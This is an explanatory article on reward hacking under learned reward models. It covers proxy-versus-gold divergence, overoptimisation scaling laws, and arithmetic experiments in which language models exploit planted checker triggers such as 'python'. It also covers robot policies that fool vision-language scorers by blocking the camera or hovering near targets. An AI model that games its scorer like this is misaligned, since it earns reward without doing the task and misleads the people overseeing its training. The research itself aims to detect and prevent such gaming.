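# When a learned reward rises but real success does not: divergence as evidence of reward gaming

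## What is compared when reward is checked against success?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that whatever earned a high reward becomes more likely. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it observes. For example, a robot's policy turns camera images into movements, and a language model's policy turns a prompt into text. The return is the sum of the rewards from one attempt, usually with later rewards discounted. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

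The task itself is not part of that procedure. The reward is the only way to convey the designer's goals to the policy, so it matters a great deal where the reward comes from.

Designers used to write the reward by hand, one task at a time. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 robot scoring methods, give the example of placing a bowl on a plate, where the reward combines a term for the distance to the target with a success condition, such as the bowl resting on the plate with the gripper open. Each new task needs its own reward function, and for some tasks nobody has one. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a simulated humanoid to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position, tasks that had no ground-truth reward function.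 People could score the attempts instead, but that is slow and expensive. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, call human evaluation the touchstone for generated images but add that labour costs make it hard to scale. So researchers use a learned scorer, a trained model whose output serves as the reward.

### Four kinds of learned scorer

The simplest kind measures how well a picture matches a sentence. CLIP, a model that learned from pairs of images and captions, has one encoder for text and one for images, and both turn their input into a vector in the same space. An image and a fitting caption get vectors that point in similar directions. Rocamonde and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as the reward:

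$$R(s)=\cos\theta=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}(s)}{|\mathbf{u}|\,|\mathbf{v}(s)|}$$

Here $s$ is the state of the environment and $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors. The text encoder produces $\mathbf{u}$ from the task description, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and $\mathbf{u}$ stays the same throughout training. The image encoder produces $\mathbf{v}(s)$ from a picture of the state, so it changes with the state. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the reward depend only on the angle between them. The reward is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

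A variant adds a second sentence describing the neutral state, here "a humanoid robot". The vectors $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ represent the goal, baseline and image, each scaled to length 1, and $L$ is the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$. The reward becomes $1-\tfrac12\|\alpha\,\text{proj}_L\mathbf{s}+(1-\alpha)\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\|^2$. At $\alpha=0$ this is the plain cosine. Increasing $\alpha$ removes more of the part of the image vector that lies off the line from "robot" to "robot kneeling", such as the look of the background.

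The next kind puts a question about the task to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text. "Is the drawer open?" yields a success estimate, and "How far along is the robot?" yields a progress estimate. Liang and colleagues stress that outputs called reward measure different things. Besides success and progress, they list comparisons between attempts, estimates of what the policy can still achieve, and mixtures. The methods for producing the number also differ. *RoboReward* (2026) describes VLMs fine-tuned to grade robot attempts from 1 to 5 at the end. *TOPReward* (2026) uses an existing VLM without extra training and derives progress from the probability that the model assigns to the task being complete. In *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026), the model receives the goal sentence, the first frame, the latest frames and its own previous estimate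 at every step. It writes a short piece of reasoning about what has changed, then a progress value between −100 and 100. The training code clips and rescales that value to produce the reward.

Image generators have their own scorers, which estimate how much people would like a picture. The oldest of the four in common use is the aesthetic predictor from *LAION-Aesthetics*. Schuhmann (2022) built it to pick attractive images out of LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images. It takes only the image's CLIP vector as input, not the prompt, so it cannot measure whether the picture shows what the user asked for. Schuhmann tried deeper networks, which had slightly lower error, but kept a linear model because its rankings looked best to the team.

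The other three, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, learned from choices between images generated for the same prompt. HPSv2 comes from *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), PickScore from *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), and ImageReward from Xu and colleagues.

| Scorer | Starting model | Human judgements behind it | Uses the prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
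| LAION aesthetic predictor, version 2 | Linear model on CLIP image vectors | Ratings from 1 to 10: 176,000 image-rating pairs for AI-generated images, plus ratings of 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs | No | Schuhmann |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,090 choices by paid annotators over 433,760 images; 645,090 of the choices form the training split | Yes | Wu and colleagues |
| PickScore | CLIP-H, a larger CLIP | 583,747 training examples from users of a web app, judging images they had asked for | Yes | Kirstain and colleagues |
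| ImageReward | BLIP, another image-text model | 136,892 compared pairs from 8,878 prompts, by trained annotators; 466 prompts kept for testing | Yes | Xu and colleagues |

(The abstract of the HPSv2 paper speaks of 433,760 pairs, but the split sizes in the paper add up to that many images.)

ImageReward learns from choices between images by comparing their scores. For a prompt $T$, a preferred image $x_i$ and a rejected image $x_j$, training minimises $-\log\sigma(f(T,x_i)-f(T,x_j))$, where $f$ is the score and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred image's score rises relative to the rejected image's. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, the scale has no natural zero, and a score of 0.9 does not mean 90 per cent.

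These scorers are useful but far from exact. PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human annotators who had not written the prompts, 60.8% for CLIP-H without fine-tuning, and 56.8% for random guessing. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore often gives the prettier image a higher score, sometimes even when it matches the prompt less well. ImageReward matched human preferences on 65.1% of test pairs, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other (65.3%), so some of the error comes from disagreement among people rather than from the model.

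HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward were all introduced as evaluation metrics, but soon became training targets too. Xu and colleagues tuned a generator on ImageReward in the paper that introduced it, and Clark, Vicol and colleagues did the same with HPSv2 and PickScore in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023). Someone who trains on one scorer can use another only for checking, as a held-out scorer. The independence of that check is doubtful when both scorers are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, as *HPSv3* (2025) notes of HPSv2 and PickScore.

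For text, the scorer is often a language-model judge, which grades a response or picks the better of two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) discusses this alongside the older practice of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. A judge replaces the human annotators with another AI model, so the reward reflects what that model fails to notice and which wording it favors. The usual training objective is the expected score minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from its starting point. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to that starting point. Unit tests and answer checkers can also supply rewards, but they are programs, not learned scorers.

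### Proxy reward and gold metric

The proxy reward is the learned scorer's output, which training pushes up. It is compared with the gold metric, a measure of success that is treated as the truth and that training does not optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used "gold-standard" to describe a fixed reward model that stands in for human raters and supplies the labels from which a proxy model learns. The gold model is generally much larger than the proxy because, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and the difference in size imitates that shortfall.

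The "gold" metric is whatever measure of success the reward is compared against, and it may itself be inaccurate. In a simulated robot task, it can come from the simulator, which holds the exact position of every object. In other tasks, people have to judge success by eye. For the humanoid, a single rater, one of the authors, labelled how many timesteps of each attempt showed the pose, and an attempt counted as a success if at least half of them did. A different rater or cut-off could have given a different result.

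Other tests evaluate the scorer itself. *RoboReward* compares scorers with human-verified labels on recordings of real robots, and reports that more accurate scorers also led to better policies. But the recordings are fixed, while a policy in training keeps producing new behaviour in response to the score. Another common test checks whether a progress estimate rises from frame to frame in successful demonstrations. Liang and colleagues object that any score that rises with time will pass this test, whether or not the task is getting done.

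In a hypothetical example, a robot in a simulator has to open a drawer, and a VLM scores each attempt from 0 to 1. During training, the average score rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The simulator also records the gold metric, which is whether the drawer is open at the end of an attempt. The drawer is open in 5% of attempts both at the start of training and at the end.

Nineteen attempts in twenty still fail, but a reader who sees only the first curve would conclude that the robot now opens the drawer most of the time and that a little more training might finish the job. Even if each successful attempt scored a full 1.0, the failed ones must average about 0.89 to bring the overall mean to 0.9. Most of them are therefore false positives, failed attempts that the scorer rates as good. The rise in the first curve is weak evidence of real success because, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate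 Overoptimization*, optimising a fixed learned reward almost always raises that reward but may or may not produce results that people actually prefer.

### Which pairs of curves diverge

Divergence is an observable pattern in which the proxy reward rises while the gold metric stalls or falls. Reward gaming, which most papers call reward hacking, is one explanation for it. In reward gaming, the policy gains proxy reward through the scorer's errors rather than by doing the task better.

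Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the proxy reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the true one. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

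Moving from policy $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy reward counts only the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic, its proxy return rises from 0 to 1 while its true return falls from 2 to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies may choose at random between actions, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Practically any learned scorer is hackable by that standard, though they note that hacking need not actually occur. A training run can show whether it did, since an earlier and a later version of the same policy can serve as $\pi$ and $\pi'$.

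The drawer robot does not meet the definition because its success rate stayed level, and Skalse and colleagues explicitly allow one return in an unhackable pair to rise while the other stays equal. A plateau, a divergence in which the gold metric stalls without falling, therefore does not meet the definition either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) is just as strict about overoptimisation, which it describes as a regime where more proxy reward strictly decreases true reward. In real measurements, a plateau can be hard to tell from a decline. Five successes in 100 test attempts followed by three could be a small decline or luck.

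A rival definition, from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), compares the optimised policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulator. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below what the base policy achieved. In the notation of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), this means $J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r})<J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $r$ is the true reward, $\tilde r$ the proxy, $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ the policy that maximises the proxy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the base policy. The same run can count as hacking under one definition but not the other, as the fourth row of this table shows (the figures are again invented).

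| Shape | Drawer score | Drawer success | Divergence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise | 0.2 → 0.9 | 5% → 85% | No |
| Constant gap | 0.4 → 0.9 | 5% → 55% | No |
| Plateau | 0.2 → 0.9 | 5% → 5% | Yes, without a fall |
| Rise, then fall | 0.2 → 0.6 → 0.9 | 5% → 40% → 10% | Yes, after the peak |
| Both flat | 0.2 → 0.2 | 5% → 5% | No |

A constant gap between reward and success is usually not a cause for alarm, because scoring every attempt too high by the same amount doesn't change how policies rank. Wang and colleagues define a "proxy gap" as the true objective minus the proxy reward, which assumes that both are on the same scale. Success rates and ImageReward scores are on different scales, so the comparison should focus on whether the two curves change direction relative to each other.

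In the fourth row, success falls from 40% to 10% while the score keeps climbing, which meets Skalse and colleagues' definition. The base-policy definition does not count it, because the final policy still does better than the untrained robot's 5%. Skalse and colleagues draw this rise and fall in success as the typical picture of reward hacking and cite earlier experiments in which the true reward collapsed suddenly. Gao and colleagues found a version of it with language models, where the gold score first grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declines. Reporting only the first and last measurements would hide the peak and make the drawer robot's 10% look like a modest gain.

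Schroeder and colleagues plot two numbers for each task: perceived success, the average of the highest progress value predicted in each attempt, and true success, the average of the highest ground-truth reward. They class high perceived success with low true success as reward hacking. When both are low, the policy has failed without gaming the reward. They call this a signal-limited failure, because the score is too flat or too noisy to learn from. The success rate is 5% in either case, so telling them apart also requires perceived success.

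## Why can a learned score rise while success does not?

An engineer who wants to train the drawer robot would probably test the scorer first. Suppose the untrained robot makes 1,000 attempts and opens the drawer in 50 of them (these numbers are invented too). The scorer passes all 50, but it also passes 19 of the 950 failures. In those 19, the gripper stopped in front of the drawer and blocked the camera's view of the closed drawer. The scorer judges 981 attempts correctly, and this accuracy of 98.1% looks good enough to train on.

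Training then makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Of the 69 attempts that earned a reward, 19 were failures with the gripper in the way, which is more than a quarter. Stopping in front of a drawer is also much easier to learn than pulling it open. Suppose the robot ends up stopping there in 900 of 1,000 attempts, while 50 attempts still succeed and the other 50 fail in ways that the scorer catches. The scorer now passes 95% of failures, up from 2%, and its accuracy is 10%. The scorer itself is the same, but its error rate depends on the attempts it judges, and training has changed those attempts.

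Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty reward checkers for language models in *Checking the Checkers*, and note that almost all the error rates they collected come from fixed sets of outputs. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) instead tracked the error rate during training. Their checker was a program that marks arithmetic answers, not a learned scorer. They put errors into it deliberately, so they knew at every step which rewards were wrong. One version accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 of 500, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave.

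They then halved the accepted range, so the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This narrower checker made fewer errors at the start but trained a worse model, possibly because it pushed every answer in the same direction.

Learned scorers can mislead in the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used these judges to train story-writing models. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, provided the gold rating. They saved one small judge at several points in its training, as its accuracy on fixed test pairs rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than the later version with 82.3%. Judges that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate at every size than judges that answered directly, but the direct judges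 produced the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings.

The gold judge came from the same model family as the other judges and also answered directly, which may have favoured the direct judges. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, the writers trained by direct judges won only 42. So the experiment is decent evidence that a judge's accuracy on fixed pairs does not determine how good its training signal will be, but much weaker evidence about which kind of judge to use.

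### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues were the first to describe this effect as a curve with a formula. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer it scored higher in each pair as preferred, and the proxies learned from 90% of those labels.

They optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy stays as it is: it writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes. For both methods, Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the starting policy as $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, so choosing from more answers means going further. The gold score $R$, set to zero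 at the start, followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

In the best-of-n formula, $\alpha$ is the initial gain per unit of distance and $\beta$ determines how fast that gain shrinks as distance grows. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the gold score at $d=2$ is $2(1-0.2)=1.6$. It peaks at 2.5 when $d=\alpha/(2\beta)=5$, then drops to 1.6 at $d=8$ and to zero at $d=10$. At that point the chosen answers are no better on average than the ones the policy gave before any optimisation, although the proxy score has climbed throughout.

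These values only illustrate the shape. The best-of-n measurements went up to 60,000 answers per prompt, a distance of about $d=3.2$. Reaching $d=5$ would take roughly 200 billion answers per prompt.

The logarithm in the second formula makes the decline more gradual. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7 and returns to zero at about 7.4. The coefficients differ between the two methods, so values fitted to one don't apply to the other. Gao and colleagues doubt that the second formula holds near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

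Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying out different shapes, which would normally be a reason for caution. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ before running the experiment up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score held up for longer. More preference data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings.

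Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because of answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, though they did not test this interpretation separately. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores for length after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score suggests, but under their assumptions it would still rise.

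### What later work confirmed and limited

The same rise and fall also occurs with methods other than the two that Gao and colleagues used. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent overoptimisation in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters trained with DPO, IPO or SLiC. These three algorithms train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

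*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies a mathematical reason for the early part of the curve. It treats the gold scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gain over the starting policy then cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of preference comparisons behind the proxy, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The $K$ term reflects the fact that the best of $n$ normal draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean, so looking through more answers brings less and less. The $M$ term is there because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers and contain no information about the rest. Once $K$ exceeds the $M$ term, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the limit.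 This accounts for a plateau. It does not by itself produce a fall, since the limit stays flat.

The results of an experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fit the prediction about data. As $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold gain with the smallest proxy followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely ($R^2=0.992$), although plain $\log M$ fit nearly as well (0.990). With either fit, the returns are poor, since 500 times as much data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The experiment selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and used no human preferences, so the law still needs to be tested in actual training.

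Fresh data can also come in rounds, with a new reward model each time. Gao and colleagues calculated that $k$ rounds would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score in reinforcement learning, if the coefficients stayed the same across rounds. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, later work found that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

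Other results fit the original picture less well. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting policy. With the reasoning judges of Raychev and colleagues, the largest policy peaked at around step 130, the next largest at around step 320, and the two smallest near the end of training. Steps and KL divergence measure different things, so the two findings don't flatly contradict each other. In another sweep by Raychev and colleagues, the gold rating was highest where the penalty for leaving the starting policy was weakest, which suggests that those runs ended before any peak.

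Optimising a flawed proxy can make the true reward rise to a peak and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis of methods that select among finished answers, in which the true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Which pattern occurs depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the outputs that optimisation selects.

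Most of these curves also use a gold model to measure quality, and Gao and colleagues say that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. If human labellers prefer answers that merely look right, the gold score could keep rising while real quality falls.

### Which false positives a policy can exploit

Many scorers have false positives that never do much harm. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors, which occur regardless of what the answer looks like, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the answer, such as a format or a keyword. A policy can learn to cause only the systematic ones. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, which also requires the trigger to earn reward reliably.

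The clearest evidence comes from experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who trained models to add and subtract several decimal numbers. At each step, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 questions, and training favoured those that received more reward than the other answers to the same question. In some runs, the checker gave full reward to any answer containing a particular word, even if the sum was wrong. Afterwards, the team tested the models on 500 new questions, with 16 answers to each.

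| Error planted in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B, % correct | OLMo3-7B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of all correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
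| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The two trigger words had very different effects because of what the models wrote along with them. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly worked through the sum as usual, so they could still get it right. Models rewarded for "python" wrote something like a Python program, followed by a made-up output, and gave that as the answer instead of doing the arithmetic.

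To make this measurable, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t}A^*(y_i).$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y_i)$ measures how much better or worse answer $y_i$ truly is than the other answers to the same question. A negative $C(t)$ means that answers containing the trigger tend to be wrong. They then trained a separate model for each of several dozen three-word phrases, using each phrase as the trigger. Before training, the phrase "reason step by" had a conditional advantage of −0.13 and a frequency of 12.8%. The model trained with this trigger came to repeat the prompt over and over, and its accuracy fell to 2%. The phrase "let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but a lower starting frequency, 5.9%. The model trained with that trigger stopped using the phrase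 and reached 89% accuracy, close to the result with an error-free checker.

Another run shows even more clearly that an error in the checker matters only if the model triggers it. This run started from a version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions. The model never wrote the word "python" during training, so the planted error never occurred and the model learned almost as if the checker were perfect. Triggers can also be hard to hit. When the checker accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain band, the share of wrong answers accepted mostly stayed below 30%, and training was only slower. The exception was a band near 300, which is about the length that answers reach under ordinary training.

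The team also tested whether the triggers' reliability mattered by making them work only some of the time. When "python" earned a false reward 80% of the time, training was much slower, but accuracy no longer collapsed for good. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger at all and learned nearly as well as with a correct checker. This pattern held only for "python"; with "Certainly" and the near misses, accuracy simply improved as the errors became rarer.

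Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to the trigger's low conditional advantage, but this can't be right under the original definition. Conditional advantage depends on which answers are truly correct, so it doesn't change with the checker's error rate. A more likely explanation is that a correct answer always earned full reward while a wrong "python" answer earned it half the time, so trying to get the sum right came to earn more on average as the model improved.

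The plateaus and collapses recurred across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. But the experiments used only one kind of arithmetic with deliberately simple errors, and a learned scorer may have many unknown triggers. Gupta and Joshi list natural cases that look similar, including a policy that collapsed onto an opening phrase its language-model judge accepted. They also describe a coding study in which faulty tests passed wrong programs and inflated the reward, yet over 800 steps the false positives did not spread or reduce accuracy on held-out problems.

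### Why false positives and false negatives differ

A false negative, a real success that the scorer rejects, removes the reward for one way of succeeding, but there are usually other ways. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case with a checker that rejected every answer in English, including correct ones. At first, it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen then switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models improved at arithmetic after a delay.

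A false positive lets the policy earn reward without succeeding. It can also stop the policy from learning, because training compares the four answers to each question with one another. Once all four contain "Certainly", all four earn full reward, so a correct sum has no advantage over a wrong one. Accuracy then stays roughly where it was when the word became standard in the answers. If the trigger also makes the answer worse, as "python" did, accuracy falls.

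False negatives can also do lasting harm. If a checker rejects everything in some area of a task, the policy has nothing to learn from there, which is a signal-limited failure. When the errors are random, it is much less clear that false positives are worse. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random false positives did slightly more harm than random false negatives, and the Qwen results above show the same pattern, but OLMo did worse with the false negatives (80.0% against 87.4%). False positives are more dangerous mainly because a policy can seek them out.

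Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, reached a similar conclusion for VLM scores in video games and simulated navigation. Their agents received a true reward of 1 for reaching the goal, plus a VLM score to guide them there. Their analysis treats the score as an estimate of future reward. Overestimates increase the bound on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one, while underestimates leave it unchanged. Because a bound only limits the worst case, this shows only that false positives can do more harm than false negatives. Huang and colleagues tested whether they do by giving agents artificial scorers with one type of error or the other, and false positives lowered the final score more.

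Some designers accept more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives. *VLAW* (2026) counts a robot's attempt as a success only if its VLM gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, because the VLM was too optimistic when simply asked whether the attempt had succeeded. The threshold clearly reduced false positives in a set of 40 hand-labelled attempts. It makes the known errors rarer, but it doesn't guarantee that a policy will find no others.

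### A score added to a true reward

There is one way to use a fallible score that cannot change which policy is best. The designer keeps a true reward, such as 1 from the simulator when the drawer opens, and adds only the change in the score from each step to the next. If $\Phi(s)$ is the score of state $s$ and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. This is potential-based shaping. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, nearly everything cancels:

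$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the designer also sets $\Phi$ to zero at the end of every attempt, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That amount depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's return equally, and the true reward alone determines which policy is best. For example, without discounting, a robot that parks its gripper in front of the drawer might gain 0.9 when it gets there and lose it again by the end of the attempt.

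Shaping does not guarantee that the robot will find the best policy quickly, or at all, because a misleading score can still lead it to explore in the wrong places. Including a true reward in the sum is not enough either. Huang and colleagues included one throughout, but false positives in the added score still hurt their agents.

When the learned score is the only reward, training has no true reward with which to compare policies. A robot rewarded with the raw score at every step gets 0.9 per step for as long as it stays parked, and one rewarded only for the final frame gets 0.9 once. In both cases, parking earns more reward than any real attempt at the task that the scorer rates lower.

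## What happened when vision-language models rewarded robots?

The robot parked in front of the drawer is invented, but robots trained on VLM scores have done much the same thing. Schroeder and colleagues trained policies on 40 tasks, such as opening a drawer, turning a stove knob, lifting a cube and pushing a pipe into an opening. Six tasks used a real robot at a table, and the rest came from four simulated benchmark suites. Every policy began with random movements. It received images from a camera on the robot's wrist and another beside the robot, along with readings of the robot's position. It had no demonstrations to copy and no signal indicating success.

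The only reward was the progress value from a learned scorer, given at every step. Schroeder and colleagues also tried potential-based shaping, which bases the reward on changes in the score, but used the plain value because it worked well enough.

They repeated the training with different scorers: their own model, SOLE-R1; general-purpose VLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro; and specialised robot scorers such as Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND. Policies trained with SOLE-R1 reached a true success rate of at least 50% on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with 7 tasks for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. The specialised scorers produced almost no success outside one simulated suite, Meta-World, where Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND got above 40% on four tasks.

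### Gaming or too little signal

Schroeder and colleagues plotted perceived success against true success for each task. Most failures with GPT-5 and the Gemini models were reward gaming, with high perceived success and near-zero true success. Most failures with SOLE-R1 were signal-limited. The robot hovered near an object, repeatedly tapped a handle or kept adjusting its grip, and the score stayed low.

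To someone who can see only the reward, a gamed run appears finished, while a signal-limited run appears stuck. An engineer would probably stop the stuck run and look for the problem.

The plot is limited as evidence of gaming because it shows only the policies at the end of training. If GPT-5 had given high progress values to random movements from the start, its points would lie in the same corner even if the policy had learned nothing about the scorer's errors. Perceived success also uses the highest progress value within an attempt, so one overrated frame is enough to raise it. But the same is true for SOLE-R1, so this cannot easily explain the difference between the scorers.

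### Occlusion, proximity and viewpoint

To find out what the scorers were getting wrong, Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 recorded attempts by hand and labeled each with one main error.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Gave credit because the scene resembled the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
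| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not settle an object's state from an incomplete view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

A general-purpose VLM might falsely report that the robot had lifted an object when something blocked the camera's view of it, or that the robot had grasped an object when the gripper was only next to it. Policies learned to produce these situations by moving objects into misleading positions or by changing the camera's view. Changing the view is easy when the camera is on the robot's wrist, since it moves with the arm.

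SOLE-R1 also had trouble with blocked views, but it usually gave them a low score. This protects against false positives, but it also means that a robot gets no reward for the many near misses it must go through before it first succeeds. The same bad camera angle can therefore lead to gaming if the reward model tends to score blocked views high, or to a signal-limited failure if it tends to score them low.

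The percentages in the table are rough because the 100 attempts cover all the methods, and the paper does not report how many belong to each. If each of the four models had 25, the first row would mean about ten false successes for GPT-5 and two for SOLE-R1, which is a clear difference, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro would differ by a single attempt. The reviewers were also judging their own model against its competitors.

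A second experiment is more convincing because it compared versions of SOLE-R1 that shared the same underlying model, computing budget and robot training. SOLE-R1 itself was trained partly on simulated demonstrations into which the team inserted random actions, so that the robot strayed from the task and sometimes recovered. (The paper calls these runs authentic failures, although they are all simulated.) Schroeder and colleagues trained another version without these runs, but still used successful videos with some stretches played backwards, which taught the model that progress can be lost.

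Policies trained on this version gamed the score much more often. They hovered near the target object, lined things up without finishing the task, or hid the failure from the camera. A scorer trained only on successes and rewound successes has little in its training to teach it the difference between a gripper near a handle and a gripper pulling it. Leaving out general training material on spatial relations also increased gaming. Leaving out the written reasoning instead made the score flat and noisy, and more failures were signal-limited.

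### The nut that never reached the peg

The final scores in that study don't show how the reward changed during training. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) plots both reward and true success over training for one task, Assemble-Nut, in which a simulated robot has to pick up a nut and put it on a peg. The reward came from Qwen3-VL-8B, a VLM that took a few frames and output 1 for success or 0 for failure. This reward rose during training, but true success stayed at zero in all five runs, even though the training method also used expert demonstrations.

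The VLM's errors on the demonstrations help explain the result. Gumbsch and colleagues cut three successful demonstrations off at every possible point and had the VLM score each clip. It gave a 1 to 5.3% of the clips in which the nut was not yet on the peg, often as soon as the robot had picked it up, but to only 0.6% of the clips in which the nut was on the peg. So a clip was about nine times as likely to earn a reward before the task was done as after it.

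An attempt in Meta-World lasted up to 100 steps, and in this run the VLM gave a reward at every step. At a false positive rate of 5.3%, an unsuccessful 100-step attempt would collect about five false rewards, even before the policy had learned how to get more of them.

Gumbsch and colleagues chose this setup to make the effect easy to see. Their main experiments queried the VLM only once, at the end of each attempt. In those experiments, policies trained with the original instructions had some success on some tasks, though far less than policies trained on the true reward. The Assemble-Nut run is best read as showing what can happen when engineers use a flawed score as the reward at every step.

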